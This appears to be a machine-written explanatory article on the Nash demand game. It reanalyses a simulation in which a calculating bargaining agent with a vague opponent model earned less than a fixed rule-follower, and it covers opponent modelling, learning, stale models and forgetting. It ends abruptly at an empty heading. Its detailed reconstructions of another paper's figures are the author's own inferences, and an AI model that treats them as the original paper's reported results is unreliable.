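# Learning agents against fixed heuristic opponents in bargaining: when optimising without an opponent model backfires

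## Bargainers that calculate, learn or follow a rule

Bargaining is the problem of dividing something that two parties can have only if they agree on the division. Economists have studied it through simple mathematical games since the 1950s, and engineers now build software agents that bargain over online sales, energy and the use of roads. Such an agent can calculate the most profitable demand from what it believes about the other side, and it can revise those beliefs as it watches the other side behave. It can also follow a rule of thumb instead.

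*Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) reports simulations in which a player that calculated its demands earned less on average than one that followed a fixed rule. The two players had 10 Czech crowns to split in each of 60 rounds. The calculating player chose each demand by looking ten rounds ahead. The rule-follower raised its demand when the previous round had left money unclaimed, and lowered or held it when the two had asked for too much. On average, across eleven versions of the calculating player that put different weights on leaving nothing unclaimed, that player earned 130.55 crowns and the rule-follower earned 141.55. The calculating player had only a vague model of its opponent and could not improve it during the game.

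### The Nash demand game

The game in that simulation has very few rules. In each round there is a fixed sum to divide, here 10, and both players name a demand, a whole number from 1 to 9, without seeing what the other asks for. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, each player receives its demand and any remainder is lost. If they add up to more than 10, neither player receives anything. Both then see what the other demanded, and a new round begins with a new 10. Four invented rounds might go like this:

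| Round | A demands | B demands | Total | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

A ends with 14 and B with 12 of the 40 available. In round 1 they left 4 unclaimed by asking for too little, and in round 3 they lost all 10 by asking for one unit too many.

The mathematician John Nash introduced the game in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). He had set out the plan in a 1950 paper of the same title for RAND, an American research institute. One can work out how two people should divide a gain by listing the properties a solution ought to have and deducing the division from them. Nash also wanted to reach an answer by modelling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses independently and no binding agreement exists beforehand. His players met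 once and could demand any amount. The repeated version, in which demands are whole numbers, is a simplification that suits computer simulation.

The game is hard because it has too many reasonable outcomes. If the other player is going to demand 4, the most profitable reply is 6, and in general the best reply to a demand of *b* is 10 − *b*. So every pair of demands that adds up to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its demand alone. There are nine such pairs, and nothing in the rules favours one over another. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lectures on bargaining, concludes that the players' beliefs about each other influence the result most. The economist Thomas Schelling had made the same point earlier, arguing that each side's demand depends on what it expects the other to accept, and that the two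 sides' expectations depend on each other.

Bargainers can fail to agree even when they have full information about the stakes. Crawford reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators in which pairs of people had until a deadline to divide 100 lottery tickets and could freely exchange messages and offers. Depending on the conditions, between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed to agree and got no tickets.

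In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games, including this one, with fixed rules among the opponents. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 percent of the sum, and OpenAI's newest demanded more. Two players who each demand 41 percent always reach a deal, but they leave 18 percent of the sum unclaimed. The figures for individual models are rough, since the nine strongest played each combination of game and opponent only once.

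### Optimising and learning are separate abilities

An *optimiser* is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward, given its estimate of how the other player will act. That estimate is its *opponent model*. An agent that calculates correctly from a false estimate is still an optimiser.

A *learner* is an agent that changes its estimates as it observes play. These estimates may be about the opponent, or only about the payoff that each of its own demands tends to bring.

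A *fixed heuristic* is a simple rule that an agent uses to choose actions and never revises. "Always demand 5" is one. So is "demand one less after a collision and one more after a round that left money over". Someone watching a few rounds could easily mistake an agent following this second rule for a learner, because its demands change in response to events, but the rule itself stays the same. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), makes the same distinction. It counts an agent that reacts only to the latest observation as fixed, and one that builds models of others and acts on them as adaptive.

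Optimising and learning are separate, though people tend to treat them as one. The calculating player that earned 130.55 crowns optimised without learning. An agent that tracks the average earnings of each demand so far, and picks demands at random in proportion to those averages, learns without optimising. Guy and colleagues also ran a version of their player that did both, and their rule-follower did neither.

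Bargainers that neither calculate nor learn are not always at a disadvantage. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a population in which each member always demands a third, half or two thirds of the good. Members meet at random, and types that earn more become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) repeats his experiment from 200 random starting mixtures, most of which end with everybody claiming half. Claiming half spreads because those who do it can settle with each other and with those who claim a third, whereas those who claim two thirds can settle only with those who claim a third. This advantage disappears if the population starts with many members who claim two thirds and few who claim half. The success of a fixed demand therefore depends on what the other bargainers claim, which a bargainer that only follows a rule cannot find out.

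The usual argument for learning is that it protects an agent from exploitation. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, note that a highly specialised bargaining agent can produce very good results but, if it cannot adapt, can be easily exploited by an adversary who knows its strategy. They list protection against exploitation among the main reasons to model an opponent, along with negotiations that use fewer resources and agreements that suit both sides.

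### From a table of probabilities to a demand

In the demand game an opponent model can be an ordinary table. Each row stands for a situation, for example "last round I demanded 5 and so did the other player". Along the row are nine probabilities, one for each demand the other player might make next. Write *s* for the situation, *a* for the agent's own demand and *b* for the other player's. The expected reward for this round is then

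$$E[\text{reward} \mid s, a] = a \times P(b \le 10 - a \mid s),$$

which is the demand multiplied by the probability that there is room for it.

Suppose the row gives the other player a 30 percent chance of demanding 4, a 60 percent chance of demanding 5 and a 10 percent chance of demanding 6. A demand of 4 always succeeds and earns 4. A demand of 5 succeeds nine times in ten and earns 4.5 on average. A demand of 6 succeeds only when the other player demands 4, and earns 1.8 on average. The optimiser therefore demands 5, which is its *best response*, the action that earns a player the most against a given behaviour of the other player. It is a best response to the behaviour described in the table, and to the actual opponent only if the table is accurate enough.

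A learner fills in the table by counting. It might start with a count of one for each of the nine demands, which treats them all as equally likely. If it then meets this situation four times and sees the other player demand 5 three times and 4 once, the counts total 13. The estimated probability is now 4/13 (about 31 percent) for a 5 and 2/13 (about 15 percent) for a 4. Guy and colleagues' learning player updates its model this way, adding one to the relevant count after each round.

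The table is large relative to the data. With nine possible demands on each side, there are 81 situations and 729 probabilities, but a 60-round game gives the agent at most 60 observations. An agent can shrink the table to a single row by ignoring the situation, as in *fictitious play*, a method from 1951 in which each player uses the frequencies of the other's past actions as a forecast. But a single row cannot represent an opponent who reacts to what happened last. Albrecht and Stone describe a general dilemma in which an agent that conditions its forecasts on too little of the history predicts unreliably, and one that conditions on too much learns too slowly. The agent cannot know for sure in advance which parts of the history matter.

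So far the agent has looked one round ahead. Its demand today may also change what the other player does tomorrow, so Guy and colleagues treat the game as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The model specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of moving from one situation to another after each action, and the reward for each move. By definition, it assumes that what comes next depends only on the present situation and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent adds up the expected rewards over a number of future rounds and chooses the plan with the highest total, which it can find by working backwards from the last round. The model treats the opponent as part of the environment, represented only by the probabilities of moving between situations.

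Planning over several rounds can change which demand is best. Suppose an opponent is demanding 5 and follows the reacting rule from above, demanding one less after a collision, one more after a round with money left over, and the same again when the demands add up to exactly 10. The best response for a single round is 5, which earns 50 over ten rounds. An agent that demands 7 throughout gets nothing in the first two rounds, while the opponent comes down to 4 and then to 3, but earns 7 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 56. No plan does better over ten rounds. With only five rounds left, forcing the opponent down would not be worthwhile, because the agent would have too little time to make up for the two rounds without earnings. If the opponent always demands 5, demanding 7 throughout earns nothing.

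A player who demands 7 in every round, whatever the other does, has made a *commitment*. Schelling showed that binding oneself in this way can influence the other side. In the demand game, the most profitable commitment is to 9, because the other player's best response is then to demand 1, as any higher demand earns nothing. The most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first, when the other side best-responds, is its *Stackelberg value*. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses this value as the benchmark for playing against a learner. Here it is 9 per round, against 5 for an even split, but a player cannot earn it if the other side does not best-respond.

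### Three comparisons behind the word "worse"

The claim that the calculating player in the simulation did worse is incomplete without a point of comparison. Three comparisons are possible, and they can give different results for the same game.

The simplest comparison is between the agent's earnings and the opponent's (130.55 against 141.55). It can be made from a single game, but earning less than the opponent is weak evidence of a mistake, because the demand game is not zero-sum. Against a player who always demands 7, the best an agent can do is demand 3, which leaves it 4 further behind every round. An agent that demands 6 from a player who always demands 2 finishes far ahead, yet earns 2 crowns a round less than it could.

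Guy and colleagues' calculating player can also be compared with a version of itself that learns. Once it could update its table, it averaged 180.91 crowns against the same rule-follower, a gain of about 39 percent, though still slightly less than the rule-follower's 184.55. Measuring performance with and without an opponent model and taking the difference is a popular way to value the model, according to Vente and colleagues. The comparison in the simulation is not perfectly clean, because the learning player also started from a different table, which contained no assumptions about the opponent. Still, a gap of 50 crowns is much harder to dismiss than one of 11.

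The last comparison is with *a simple rule in the agent's place*, facing the same opponent. It matters most to someone deciding whether calculating is worth the effort, and it is the only one of the three that could show that calculating left the agent worse off. The figures from Guy and colleagues cannot settle it, because none of the five pairings they report has a rule-follower on both sides. The rule earned 141.55 crowns against the calculating player, but it might have earned a different amount against another rule-follower. A closely related measure in learning theory is *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the single best action in hindsight.

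## A simulation in which the optimiser earns less than the rule-follower

Guy and colleagues wanted a bargaining program that could coordinate with another party through its demands alone, without messages, a mediator or any exchange of private data. Their example was a buyer and a seller haggling online. The group's earlier work had assumed that the opponent's behaviour is known, which is rarely true in practice, so the new program could also learn. In one of the five pairings they simulated, it earned less than a rule-follower, although they were not trying to show that calculation can backfire. The work was published in the journal IEEE Access in 2022 and posted as a preprint in 2024, so citations may give either year.

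All five pairings had 60 rounds, 10 crowns a round and ten-round planning, and both players always started from a demand of 3. The learners updated their tables by counting, which assumes that the opponent's way of reacting stays constant, as it does for a rule-follower but not for another learner.

### What the optimiser was optimising

The calculating player did not simply maximise its earnings. Its reward had two parts. Write *a* for its own demand, *b* for the other player's, and ω for a weight between 0 and 1. The reward for one round is

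$$R = (1-\omega)\,a\,\chi - \omega\,|10 - a - b|,$$

where χ is 1 if the two demands fit within the 10 crowns and 0 if they do not. The part before the minus sign is the player's own profit. The rest is a penalty for missing a total of exactly 10, in either direction.

When ω = 0, the reward depends only on profit. When ω = 1, profit is not part of the formula, and the reward is highest whenever the demands add up to 10, so taking 1 crown and leaving 9 is as good as taking 9 and leaving 1. The average of 130.55 crowns comes from eleven versions of the player, each with a different ω, so just one of them was maximising only its own profit.

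Guy and colleagues describe the penalty as a way of negotiating indirectly. A player that loses reward when money goes unclaimed has to fit its demand to the one it expects from its opponent. The opponent sees the new demand and may adjust its own. On this reading, ω measures how willing a player is to negotiate, and Guy and colleagues suggest it could also represent a personality trait.

The paper also gives the reward in a worked-out form, which is *a* − ω(10 − *b*) if the demands fit and −ω(10 − *b*) if they clash. This form agrees with the original formula when the demands fit, but not when they clash. For example, if *a* = 6, *b* = 5 and ω = 1, the original formula gives −1, because the total is one crown too high, while the worked-out form gives −5.

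The discrepancy matters because the two forms reward different behaviour. In the worked-out form, the player loses ω(10 − *b*) whatever it demands, so the weight cannot change which demand is best in a single round. The weight can matter only if the player plans ahead. A player with a positive weight collects more reward in later rounds if its opponent demands more, so it has a reason to steer the opponent towards high demands. The original formula has no such bonus, but its penalty for demanding one crown too many is no larger than its penalty for leaving one crown unclaimed, even though the first mistake destroys all 10 crowns. Guy and colleagues refer to the original formula when they describe the experiments. If their program used the worked-out form, the optimiser was partly rewarded for its opponent's high demands.

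### A rule that takes up the slack

The opponent in the simulation draws each demand at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The centre of that distribution depends only on the previous round. If the two demands fitted, the rule takes its last demand and adds a share of the unclaimed money, in proportion to what it had claimed:

$$b + \frac{b}{a+b}\,(10 - a - b) = \frac{10\,b}{a+b}.$$

On the right-hand side, the rule divides its own claim in the last round by the total claimed, then demands that fraction of the 10 crowns. After a clash in which it had demanded more than 5, this lowers its demand. After a clash in which it had demanded 5 or less, the rule instead centres on the same demand again, on the reasoning that the other player must have asked for much more.

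| Optimiser's last demand | Rule's last demand | Result | Centre of the rule's next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 crowns unclaimed | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 crown unclaimed | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6 | exact fit | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | clash | 5.5 |
| 5 | 8 | clash | 6.2 |
| 6 | 5 | clash | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | clash | 4 |

If the optimiser asks for less than half, this opponent ends up with the difference. When the optimiser stays at 4, the rule drifts up from 5 to about 6, where the two demands add up to the full sum. Asking for more than half gains the optimiser little. If it moves up to 6 while the rule is at 5, the demands clash, and the rule then centres on 5 again. The rule lowers its demand only when it had asked for more than half, and then only part of the way. At or below an even split, it behaves much like a committed player, apart from the random variation in its demands.

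Guy and colleagues present the rule as a summary of how people behave in experiments. One of the two works they cite for this, *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011), pools data from seven papers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and the other, the responder, accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Responders were less likely to accept a given offer if the previous offer had been larger. With experience, they also accepted high offers more often and rejected low ones more often. This is evidence that the previous round influences what people do next, but not that they follow the formula, because a responder never names a demand and the responders in these experiments met a different partner each time.

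### Results of the five pairings

In each pairing, Guy and colleagues varied the weight of every optimiser and averaged the results. Each of the 60 rounds was worth 10 crowns, so two players could earn at most 600 crowns together.

| Test | Player A | Player B | Mean profit of A | Mean profit of B | Range of A's profit | Rounds with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optimiser with a vague, fixed model | Rule-follower | 130.55 | 141.55 | 84–218 | 51.52% |
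| 2 | Optimiser that learns | Rule-follower | 180.91 | 184.55 | 170–190 | 66.36% |
| 3 | Optimiser that does not learn | The same | 219.12 | 219.12 | 179–298 | 76.58% |
| 4 | Optimiser that learns from scratch | The same | 267.38 | 267.38 | 152–310 | 92.18% |
| 5 | Optimiser that learns after 30 training rounds | The same | about 282 | about 282 | 152–328 | 97.48% |

The optimiser in Test 1 modelled the rule with the rule's own formula, so it correctly predicted where the rule's next demand would centre in every situation. However, it overestimated the spread, using a standard deviation of 3 when the real one was 1. When the rule centres on 5, it demands exactly 5 about 40 percent of the time, and 3 or less about 6 percent of the time. The optimiser's model put these chances at 15 and 28 percent. A demand of 7 succeeds only if the rule demands 3 or less, so the optimiser overestimated its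 chance of success nearly fivefold.

The learner in Test 2 began with less information, since its table treated all nine demands as equally likely in every situation. Its opponent gained almost as much from the learning as the learner did, earning 43 crowns more than in Test 1, because the two reached a deal in two-thirds of rounds instead of half.

In the remaining tests, two optimisers faced each other. In Test 3 both kept the uniform table throughout the game. In Test 4 they started from the same table but updated it as they played. In Test 5 they first played 30 preliminary rounds to fill in their tables, then kept learning during the game, and they collected 94 percent of the money available. The two players' averages are equal in Tests 3 and 4 because every pair of weights also occurs with the roles reversed, so an uneven division in one game is offset by the reverse division in another.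 Individual games could still be uneven. The best result for one player in Test 5 was 328 crowns, which left at most 272 for the other.

Guy and colleagues conclude that their method raised a player's average profit by more than 50 percent over the rule when it started without information, and by about 65 percent when it started with a trained model. They do not say which averages they compared. But some of the gain comes from a change of opponent. In Tests 3 to 5 the optimiser faced another optimiser, which adjusts to fit the sum, instead of a rule that holds at 5 after a clash. In the two tests that included a rule-follower, the method had a much smaller advantage or none.

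### Why the optimiser fell behind

When reporting Test 1, Guy and colleagues tentatively suggest that the optimiser had to do the adapting because the rule-follower's way of deciding was fixed. They later explain more fully that the optimiser implicitly cooperates with its opponent but lacks a correct model of it, while the opponent does not cooperate at all. As a result, they write, "the agent's effort brings more profit to the opponent than to itself".

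The rule's formula shows how this could happen. Whenever the optimiser demands less, the rule's share rises in the next round, and after a clash the rule often leaves the optimiser to lower its demand. A player with a high ω has a strong incentive to do so, because its reward depends mainly on the players claiming the whole sum and very little on how they divide it.

The effect of the wrong model is harder to separate out. An optimiser with ω = 1 would accommodate this opponent even with a perfect forecast, because the original reward formula gives it no reason to prefer a 6–4 split in its own favour over a 4–6 split against it. A more accurate model would help it avoid clashes and leftovers, but would not make it ask for more. Measuring how much the vague model reduced the optimiser's earnings would require comparing it with an accurate model at ω = 0, where the player seeks only profit.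 Guy and colleagues did not run an optimiser with an accurate model against the rule. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a parallel in language models, where negotiators who knew more about their partner tended to make concessions for which they got little in return.

The results for individual weights are consistent with accommodation, but they also show that accommodating was not a financial mistake. Two of the eleven games in Test 1 can be reconstructed from the lowest and highest values that Guy and colleagues give. The lowest combined profit, 153 crowns, is the sum of the optimiser's lowest profit, 84, and the rule-follower's lowest, 69, so both must come from the same game, which according to the text had ω = 0.5. The highest combined profit, 487, is the sum of the two highest individual profits, 218 and 269, and came at ω = 1.

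The optimiser finished 15 crowns ahead of the rule-follower at ω = 0.5, where both players earned the least, and 51 behind at ω = 1, where both earned the most. At ω = 1 the two reached a deal in 57 of the 60 rounds, and in those rounds the optimiser demanded 3.8 on average and the rule-follower 4.7. The optimiser took the smaller share but earned more than in any other game. If we ranked the optimisers by their lead over the opponent, the ω = 0.5 player, which earned 84 crowns, would come out ahead of the ω = 1 player, which earned 218.

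Guy and colleagues also write that profits rose with the weight. This cannot hold over the whole range, because profits were lowest in the middle of it.

### One game for each weight

The lowest and highest values in the tables show differences between weights, and Guy and colleagues don't report how much results would vary between games with the same weight. They also don't state how many games they ran for each weight, but their averages suggest it was one. The optimiser's 130.55 is 1,436 divided by 11, and the rule-follower's 141.55 is 1,557 divided by 11. The success rate of 51.52 percent is 340 of the 660 rounds in eleven games. The averages in Test 2 also correspond to whole numbers of crowns over eleven games.

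A single game is weak evidence when the opponent chooses its demands partly at random. If a player always demands 5 and succeeds in 70 percent of rounds, its earnings over 60 rounds would typically differ from their average by about 18 crowns through luck alone. Averaging over the eleven games reduces this variation, but each game had a different optimiser.

The average gap of 11 crowns in Test 1 also depends heavily on one weight. The optimiser fell behind by 121 crowns in total over the eleven games, and 51 of these came from the game with ω = 1. In the other ten games, the average gap was 7 crowns. The optimiser did earn less than the rule-follower on average, but this is weak evidence that a vague model generally makes an optimiser earn less.

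The learner also earned 3.64 crowns less than its opponent on average, but the evidence for this gap is even weaker. In the game with the highest combined profit, 406 crowns, the learner earned 190 and the rule-follower 216. That game accounts for 26 of the 40 crowns by which the learner trailed over all eleven games. In the other ten, the two were nearly level. Learning thus removed most of the gap but did not put the learner ahead.

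Learning raised the optimiser's profit by 50 crowns on average, but not in every game. The learner earned between 170 and 190 crowns, while the optimiser that did not learn earned between 84 and 218. At ω = 1, the optimiser that kept its vague model to the end earned more than any learner. It knew from the first round where the rule's demands would centre, which the learner had to discover during the game. With learning, the weight ω made little difference to either player's profit.

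### Demanding 5 in every round

The result for two optimisers that do not learn (Test 3) is odd, because the method predicts something else. Each player assumed that the other was equally likely to make any of the nine demands, whatever had happened before. A demand of *a* then fits with probability (10 − *a*)/9, and the expected profit is

$$\frac{a\,(10-a)}{9},$$

which is highest at *a* = 5. The expected distance from a total of 10 is also smallest at 5. A player with this model should therefore demand 5 at every weight and under both printed forms of the reward. Planning ten rounds ahead makes no difference, because the forecast for later rounds does not depend on what anyone does now. Both players should have demanded 5 from the second round to the last. With the 3 crowns from the opening round, that makes 3 + 59 × 5 = 298 crowns each.

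The best result in Test 3 was 298 crowns each, with a deal in every round, but Guy and colleagues report full success only where both weights were at least 0.5. If the eleven weights were evenly spaced, 36 of the 121 pairs meet this condition, and the other 85 must have averaged a success rate of almost exactly two thirds to give the overall rate of 76.58 percent.

These numbers would result if a player with a weight of 0.5 or more always demanded 5, and a player with a lower weight cycled through 5, 6 and 4. A cycling player's demand for 6 fails against an opponent who asks for 5, or against another cycling player who asks for 6 in the same round. Its demands for 5 and 4 succeed. Over all 121 pairs, this gives an average profit of 219.12 crowns, a success rate of 76.58 percent, a lowest profit of 179 and a highest of 298, which are exactly the four figures that Guy and colleagues report.

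The pattern does not explain why a player would cycle, because a model that makes the same forecast in every situation gives the player no reason to change their demand. Either the low-weight players were using some other model or there was an error in the calculation, and Guy and colleagues do not discuss this. The table for this test also has a misprint, since the lowest combined profit it gives, 504 crowns, is higher than the average, 438.23.

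This affects what the later tests can show about learning. Guy and colleagues credit learning and better starting information for the rise from 219 crowns to 267 and then 282. If the players in Test 3 had demanded 5 throughout, as their model implies, they would have averaged 298, more than the learners in either test. Learning would then have appeared to lower earnings slightly. In these games, it seems to have corrected most of a fault that the players should not have had.

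Always demanding 5 would also have done well against the rule-follower. Guy and colleagues never tried it, but they specify the rule completely, so the strategy's earnings can be estimated by hand. When the rule centres on 5, it demands 5 or less about 70 percent of the time. Against a player who always demands 5, the rule centres on 5 again after demanding 5, on about 5.5 after demanding 6, and on about 4.4 after demanding 4. Its demands therefore stay close to an even split, and the success rate stays near 70 percent. The player who always demands 5 earns roughly 3.5 crowns a round, or a little over 200 in a game.

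The player who always demands 5 earned well above the 130.55 crowns of the optimiser with the vague model, and more than the learner's 180.91. Only the optimiser with ω = 1 earned more, in its single game. The player who always demands 5 also cannot end up behind this opponent, because they reach a deal only when the opponent asks for 5 or less. The optimiser with the vague model therefore did much worse than a simple rule did in its place. This is stronger evidence that optimising backfired than the 11-crown gap between the optimiser and its opponent.

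The size of the learner's table plausibly explains its shortfall. Suppose the learner starts with a count of one for each demand and, in some situation, has seen the rule demand 6 once. The counts for that situation now total 10. Five of them are for demands of 5 or less, so asking for 5 has an expected profit of 2.5. Seven are for demands of 6 or less, so asking for 4 has an expected profit of 2.8. A learner that maximises expected profit one round ahead therefore switches to 4 because of one random draw, and the rule then tends to raise its demand to take what the learner has left.

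A player who always demands 5 would earn nothing in any round against an opponent who insists on 6.

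## How a wrong opponent model produces a losing demand

If the opponent is certain to ask for 6 crowns, a demand of 3 earns 3 and a demand of 4 earns 4, but a demand of 5 earns nothing. The payoff rises by one crown for every crown demanded until the two demands add up to 10, and demanding one crown more reduces it to zero.

Because of this cliff, slightly overestimating the opponent's demand costs much less than slightly underestimating it. An agent that expects this opponent to demand 7 asks for 3 and gives up 1 crown, while one that expects 5 asks for 5 and gives up all 4 crowns it could have had.

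An optimiser that is unsure where the cliff lies works with the expected reward, *a* × P(*b* ≤ 10 − *a*). Raising the demand from *a* to *a* + 1 brings one more crown whenever the larger demand still fits, and loses *a* crowns whenever the opponent asks for exactly 10 − *a*. The increase therefore pays only if

$$P(b = 10-a \mid b \le 10-a) < \frac{1}{a+1}.$$

Going from 4 to 5 is worthwhile if the opponent asks for exactly 6 in less than one in five of the rounds where a 4 would succeed. Going from 7 to 8 is worthwhile if the opponent asks for exactly 3 in less than one in eight of the rounds where a 7 would succeed, so the higher the current demand, the surer the agent has to be that raising it won't make it fail.

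Small errors in the model's probabilities cause only small losses. If the model misjudges each P(*b* ≤ 10 − *a*) by at most ε, its forecast of the payoff from demanding *a* is off by at most *a*ε, and the agent loses at most ε times the sum of the best demand and the one it chose. With an error of 5 percentage points and demands of 4 and 5, this bound is 0.45 crowns a round. Large losses come from models that predict the wrong demand, which can happen in several ways. In each case below, the agent plans one round at a time and the opponent ignores what the agent does.

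### No information

An optimiser with no information about its opponent might treat all nine demands as equally likely, which makes 5 look like the best demand. Against a rule that always demands 7, a demand of 5 clashes in every round. If the optimiser never updates its model, its calculated expected payoff stays at 2.78 crowns a round, or 167 crowns over 60 rounds, while both it and the rule earn nothing.

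A learner that starts with a count of one for each demand gets out of this quickly. Its expected reward for the three demands that matter changes as follows:

| 7s seen so far | Demand 3 | Demand 4 | Demand 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2.67 | **2.78** |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | **2.50** |
| 2 | **2.45** | 2.18 | 2.27 |

The learner asks for 5 twice, earns nothing either time, and asks for 3 from then on. Over 60 rounds it earns 58 × 3 = 174 crowns and the rule earns 58 × 7 = 406. No demand earns more than 3 a round against this rule, so not knowing the rule cost the learner only 6 crowns.

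The delay depends on how the learner stores its observations. If it starts with a count of ten for each demand instead of one, it needs 14 losing rounds to adapt. If it keeps a separate row for each combination of last demands, as the learner of Guy and colleagues did, it has to learn that the opponent demands 7 twice, once in the row where it last demanded 5 and the opponent 7, and again in the row where it last demanded 3 and the opponent 7. From their opening position of 3 and 3, it loses rounds 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and ends with 165 crowns.

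Language models can be slow to identify an opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's stated beliefs about its opponent in games where each side either cooperates or defects. When the opponent always cooperated, the model sometimes misread it in the early rounds and chose the less profitable action, and it identified the opponent only by rounds 11 to 20. A model may not use the record of past play even when it can see it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained as buyer and seller 20 times in a row with access to the earlier negotiations. For most pairs of prompts, rewards in the last five negotiations were about the same as in the first five.

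An agent can also rely on theory and assume that its opponent bargains as a perfectly rational player would. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, tested this assumption with their entry to a competition in which people and AI agents took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with delay. Their agent calculated the theoretical share, then adjusted its demands to what earlier players had obtained in the same configuration. They replayed thousands of its games without this adjustment and its other empirical safeguards. Playing by theory alone lowered its rating by 418 to 678 points, or about 5 to 8 percentile points, even when the recorded decisions of the real opponents determined every reply. A version that proposed and accepted only even splits lost almost as much, 443 to 603 points. Because the score is relative, an agent could lose points by earning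 a normal amount where others earned more.

### The right centre and the wrong spread

Now suppose the opponent's demand varies around 7 with a spread of 1, so the probability of a demand *b* is proportional to exp(−(*b* − 7)²/2). The optimiser's model has the right centre but a spread of 3. Guy and colleagues' non-learning optimiser had this fault when it faced their rule-follower.

| Demand | Expected reward if the spread were 3 | True expected reward |
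|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.11 | **2.11** |
| 4 | **2.14** | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 0.29 |

The optimiser demands 4 because it estimates a 53 percent chance that the opponent will demand 6 or less, when the true chance is 30 percent. It expects to earn less than 0.03 crowns more per round by demanding 4 instead of 3, but it actually earns 0.90 crowns less, or 54 crowns less over 60 rounds. The error in the spread alone reduces its earnings by 43 percent.

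An error in the opponent model loses money only when it changes the optimiser's demand, so the same error can also be harmless. If the opponent's demand centres on 5 instead of 7, the optimiser with the correct spread asks for 4 crowns and has an expected payoff of 3.77. The optimiser that assumes a spread of 3 also asks for 4, although it underestimates its expected payoff as 2.89.

### An opponent who has changed

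A stale model is one that was accurate once. For 30 rounds the opponent asks for 3, and the agent has learned to ask for 7. Then the opponent moves to 7 and stays there. An agent that uses plain frequencies remembers thirty 3s, and after *m* rounds of 7s it still puts the probability of a 3 at 30/(30 + *m*). It goes on asking for 7 as long as

$$7 \times \frac{30}{30+m} > 3,$$

that is, until *m* reaches 40. After 40 losing rounds the two demands look equally good, and one more 7 settles the matter. In a 60-round game the agent would never get that far. It would earn nothing in the second half, in which it could have earned 90 crowns.

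The delay is proportional to the length of the history, with four losing rounds for every three rounds of the old behaviour. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives the general form for learners that rely on averages over time. The bias left by a change shrinks to 1/(*n* + 1) of its original size only after *n* times as many further steps as came before the change. Here *n* is 40/30, so the remaining fraction is 3/7. This is the share of old behaviour in the history at which a demand of 7 no longer has a higher estimated payoff than a demand of 3.

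Opponents change their behaviour because they are learning too, and sometimes to confuse a learner. Ji, Zhang, Sim and colleagues (2014), in *A one-shot bargaining strategy for dealing with multifarious opponents*, tested their bargaining program against agents that kept switching strategy to confuse it. When other agents change their behaviour, the consequences of an agent's own actions can change even if the environment stays the same (*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

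### What forgetting buys and what it costs

The usual remedy is to let old observations fade. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011), in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, multiply every count by a factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding the newest observation:

$$\kappa_t(b) = \lambda\,\kappa_{t-1}(b) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the opponent has just demanded } b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

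With λ = 1 this is the plain count, and with λ = 0 the agent responds only to the opponent's last action. Each round changes the total weight from *n* to λ*n* + 1, so with λ = 0.9 it never exceeds 10.

In the stale case, a factor of 0.9 cuts the delay from 40 losing rounds to 8, and even an endless history of 3s would raise this only to 9. Faster forgetting shortens the delay further but leaves the agent with less evidence when the opponent has not changed at all:

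| Forgetting factor λ | Losing rounds after 30 rounds at 3 | Observations the estimate is worth against a steady opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 40 | all of them |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally noisy estimate. A plain count gives a more precise estimate with every round, but with λ = 0.9 the agent's estimate in round 1,000 is only as precise as a plain count's after 19 rounds.

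This uncertainty costs money when the best demand is only slightly better than the next. Suppose a steady opponent randomly asks for 5 in 90 percent of rounds and for 6 in the rest. The best demand is 5, which earns 4.5 on average, while a demand of 4 always earns 4. An agent should drop to 4 only if it puts the chance of a 6 above 20 percent. Take a plain counter with 100 rounds behind it and a forgetting agent with λ = 0.9, both holding the correct estimate of 10 percent. The opponent then asks for 6 twice in a row, as it will about once in a hundred rounds. The plain counter's estimate rises to 11.8 percent, so it keeps asking for 5, but the forgetting agent's estimate rises to 27.1 percent. If the opponent then returns to 5, the forgetting agent asks for 4 in the next three rounds and earns one crown less in each.

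In this example, λ = 0.9 costs a few crowns per hundred rounds against a steady opponent and saves dozens after a jump. Whether it pays off overall depends on how often opponents jump, which the agent does not know. Smyrnakis and Leslie therefore object to a fixed factor, which someone has to choose in advance. Their method raises or lowers λ during play, whichever would have made the opponent's latest action more probable. In three test problems, including a simulated disaster response, it settled on a solution about as fast as the older variants or faster. All of their tests involved agents with a common goal, so no partner had a reason to exploit the adjustment.

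### Starting again after a jump

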